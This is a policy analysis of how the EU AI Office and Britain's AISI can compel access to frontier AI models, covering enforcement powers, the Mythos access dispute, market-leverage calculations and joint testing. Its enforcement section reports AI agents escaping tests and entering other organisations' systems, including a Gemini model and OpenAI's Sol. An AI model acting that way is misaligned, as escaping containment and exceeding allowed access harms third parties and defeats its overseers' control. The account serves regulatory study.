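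The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, the computers that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing. AISI is not known to have had access this deep to any closed model.

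Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's ties to the provider, including any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Private testers who already work inside OpenAI or Anthropic would have to declare those ties, but the rule does not automatically exclude them.

The regulation also lets the Commission issue an emergency order keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. This could matter a great deal, because a model may be obsolete by the time a fine is final. The provider must get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can then go to the EU's Court of Justice. However, a company might challenge the emergency power itself, since Article 93 mentions only requests and the power to issue orders comes from the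 Commission's own procedural rules.

The European Commission explains that a provider has to tell it once the provider knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced. The provider does not have to submit the model for a test and wait for the result before release. The AI Office has to choose a model to test and give its reasons, so testing before release is not routine.

### Four months of enforcement

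The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative. About thirty companies received requests, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said that the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

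By 11 September, several AI agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. That day, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The AI Office can attach a deadline and a fine to its requests, which is a real advantage over a voluntary system. AISI can only ask again when it finds a company's answer inadequate.

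Disclosure is still inconsistent. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had therefore not yet demanded access to either company's models, restricted them or fined either company. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during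 a test, but the reports of planned investigations do not mention Google.

Staffing may partly explain the slow start. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers but needed political backing, money and expertise to use them.

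### The dispute over models still in testing

The investigations may depend on one sentence in Article 2(8), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act if it happens before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act therefore doesn't cover the escapes, because they happened during tests. But the Commission told Soares that providers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

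Each side has some support in the text. The exemption is broad, but a duty to assess a model's risks would be nearly useless if it began on the day of release. One way to reconcile the two readings is that a developer has no duties for a model it never deploys, but must have managed the risks from the beginning for any model it puts on the market. No court has yet ruled on this.

The Commission has at least three ways round the exemption:

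- The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real companies. But the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, which is an awkward description of an escape.
- Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending at a model's first deployment, including deployment inside the company. A model that employees already use for their work would then be covered even if nobody outside could buy it. Apollo accepts that some uncertainties remain.
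- One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, an exemption for models that have not yet reached the market may not protect it.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, focused on when a product goes on sale. If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission will have deep access to models at about the time customers get them, and little say over the months of internal use beforehand.

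Even a successful order to restrict a model might leave the underlying cause in place. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut down that model and is using another. He would rather regulators checked whether companies keep the promises they made when they signed the EU's code of practice, and perhaps cut those companies' agents off from the internet until the companies have fixed the problem.

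### The EU's wait for Mythos

The Commission's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows that a large market can give a regulator little leverage when another government objects. AISI, which has no legal powers, tested Mythos in April 2026. The EU was still asking for access at the end of May, when Commission officials travelled to San Francisco, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The two sides had met four or five times by early June, The Next Web reports, and Anthropic then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model.

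Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the EU lost the offer (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). DigitalToday reports that Anthropic told the EU it needed US government approval, so the Commission also had to negotiate with Washington. ENISA may since have begun testing Mythos 5, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a post on a minor website, 0dev's *Anthropic Grants EU Cybersecurity Agency Access to Test Restricted Mythos 5 Model*.

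Regnier said in the spring that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The offer collapsed before those powers began, so it is unknown how Anthropic would have answered a formal demand. The obstacle in June was an American order, which a European fine could not have lifted. OpenAI had given the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May without being compelled to.

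### What a market is worth as a threat

A rough calculation shows why market size matters. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $50 billion a year, with 15 per cent from the EU and 3.5 per cent from Britain. These shares are assumptions, since developers do not publish exact figures.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue the developer would lose by leaving | $7.5 billion | $1.75 billion |
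| Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Fine as a share of local revenue | 20% | 86% |

A company would much rather pay the European fine, or comply, than give up the European market. In Britain the same fine would take most of a year's British sales, so a company that expected to pay it repeatedly might leave. Britain therefore could not match the EU's leverage by copying its penalties. The loss from leaving is also smaller than the table suggests, because the company would save the cost of serving those customers.

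The company's own government can impose harsher penalties. Wilful violations of American export controls carry up to 20 years in prison, and executives are unlikely to risk that for 3.5 per cent of revenue.

Countries could gain leverage by acting together. If Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada all required the same test before release and accepted one another's results, a developer would face one procedure instead of four and would lose access to all four markets if it refused.

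### If Britain demands a model and Washington objects

Suppose Parliament has passed a law that gives AISI 20 working days of access to each new frontier model before it goes on sale in Britain. An American company finishes a model on 1 March and plans to launch it worldwide on 1 April. AISI demands access at once. The White House asks the company to refuse until American agencies have had the model for 30 days, much as it reportedly did in September 2026, when no such law existed.

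The company could give AISI the model anyway. No American law would stop it, because officials have only made a request. But those officials will review its next model and may also decide on its government contracts. Or it could launch in Britain without the test and face a fine or a ban.

Its cheapest choice is probably to let the Americans finish first and delay the British launch. AISI would get the model at the end of March and finish about four weeks later. Four weeks of British revenue come to about $135 million on the figures above, but the real loss would be much smaller because customers would keep paying for the previous model.

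Britain then has to decide whether to enforce its law. It could waive the test so that British companies get the model on 1 April, but the next developer would expect a waiver too. If it insists on the test, its banks and hospitals will wait a month for a tool that could help them find flaws in their systems, while attackers abroad may already be using it.

The White House could drop its request, leave it in place or turn it into an order. The company would have to obey an order, and the model would then stay out of Britain until one of the two governments changed its position.

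| Outcome | Britain loses | The company loses | The United States loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI gets the model at once | Perhaps some American goodwill | Favour with its own government | Its head start in securing American systems |
| Americans test first; British launch slips | About four weeks without the model | At most $135 million in sales | Little |
| Britain waives the test | Its test before release, and the credibility of its law | Little | Any warning from AISI before launch |
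| American order; Britain enforces its law | The model | Up to $1.75 billion a year if this covers all its models | Export revenue and some of an ally's trust |

Because a ban would hurt Britain as well, the company and the White House may doubt that a minister would impose one. The threat is more believable if the law applies automatically, so that lobbying the minister cannot change the outcome. Parliament could soften such a rule by letting AISI accept American test results in place of its own, provided it received the full data. AISI would then rely on a foreign government to test thoroughly, but British users would not have to wait for AISI to run its own tests.

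### Access and evidence for smaller institutes

Most institutes cannot threaten to shut developers out of a large market, so they have had to find other ways to get evidence. Singapore's institute, among the most active, joined the British and American institutes in November 2024 for the international network's first joint test. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model, for general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. The main aim was to learn why institutes testing the same model might get different results.

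Singapore and Japan then led a second joint test, in early 2025, of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu, Swahili and Japanese. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and an AI judge check the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the kind of harm. A smaller institute can do this work better than AISI, because a tester in London may not notice that a refusal in Telugu still gives away the dangerous information. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking.

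Joint tests spread methods quickly, but they have mostly used models that were already public. Results on unreleased models are harder to share because AISI receives these models under agreements with their developers, and passing on what it learns could breach confidentiality. AISI has cooperation agreements with several other institutes, including Singapore's since 2024 and Australia's since May 2026, but these cannot release an institute from its promises to a company. Even when AISI can share a conclusion, a partner that has not seen the model cannot check it independently.

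A smaller country can also deal directly with a developer. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025, as it opened an office in Tokyo. A company that wants customers in a country has reason to stay on good terms with its government, so Japan has some leverage without having to make threats. The memorandum does not guarantee early access to any particular model.

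Once a model is released, anybody can buy an account and test it. In late 2024 Singapore's technology regulator recruited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four available models, including Claude. Tests after release come too late to change the launch, though the developer can still fix the product or its successor. Testers also get only a customer's access. A company may suspend the account of a tester who repeatedly asks how to attack a power station, so an institute needs the developer's permission to keep doing such tests for long.

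### Why open-weight models are easy to test and impossible to recall

An institute needs nobody's permission to study an open-weight model. It can download the weights, strip out the safeguards, fine-tune the model and read its internal calculations without the developer knowing. This is deeper technical access than most institutes have ever had to a closed model. But the institute cannot download the developer's own test results, its training records or earlier versions of the model.

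They also need the hardware. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A tester needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold the model at full precision. A compressed version would fit on fewer chips but might behave slightly differently.

The AI Act applies to open-weight models that pose systemic risks, and the Commission could request that a Chinese developer withdraw one. The developer could take down its download page, but it doesn't know who already has copies and can't delete those copies. European governments could still order hosting sites and cloud companies in their own territory to stop offering the model, and could forbid banks and hospitals from using it. Law-abiding organisations would obey these orders, but criminals could keep using their copies.

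An access law would have to apply before the weights are published, when governments have the least leverage over foreign developers. A company that gives its model away may earn almost nothing in Europe. If its worldwide turnover is below €500 million, the largest possible fine is €15 million. The Commission may struggle to collect even that if the company has no offices or assets in the EU, because courts outside the EU generally do not enforce foreign penalties.

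Tests of closed models can give some warning instead. If an institute finds a new hacking ability in one, hospitals, banks and utilities can use the few months before open-weight models gain the same ability to prepare.
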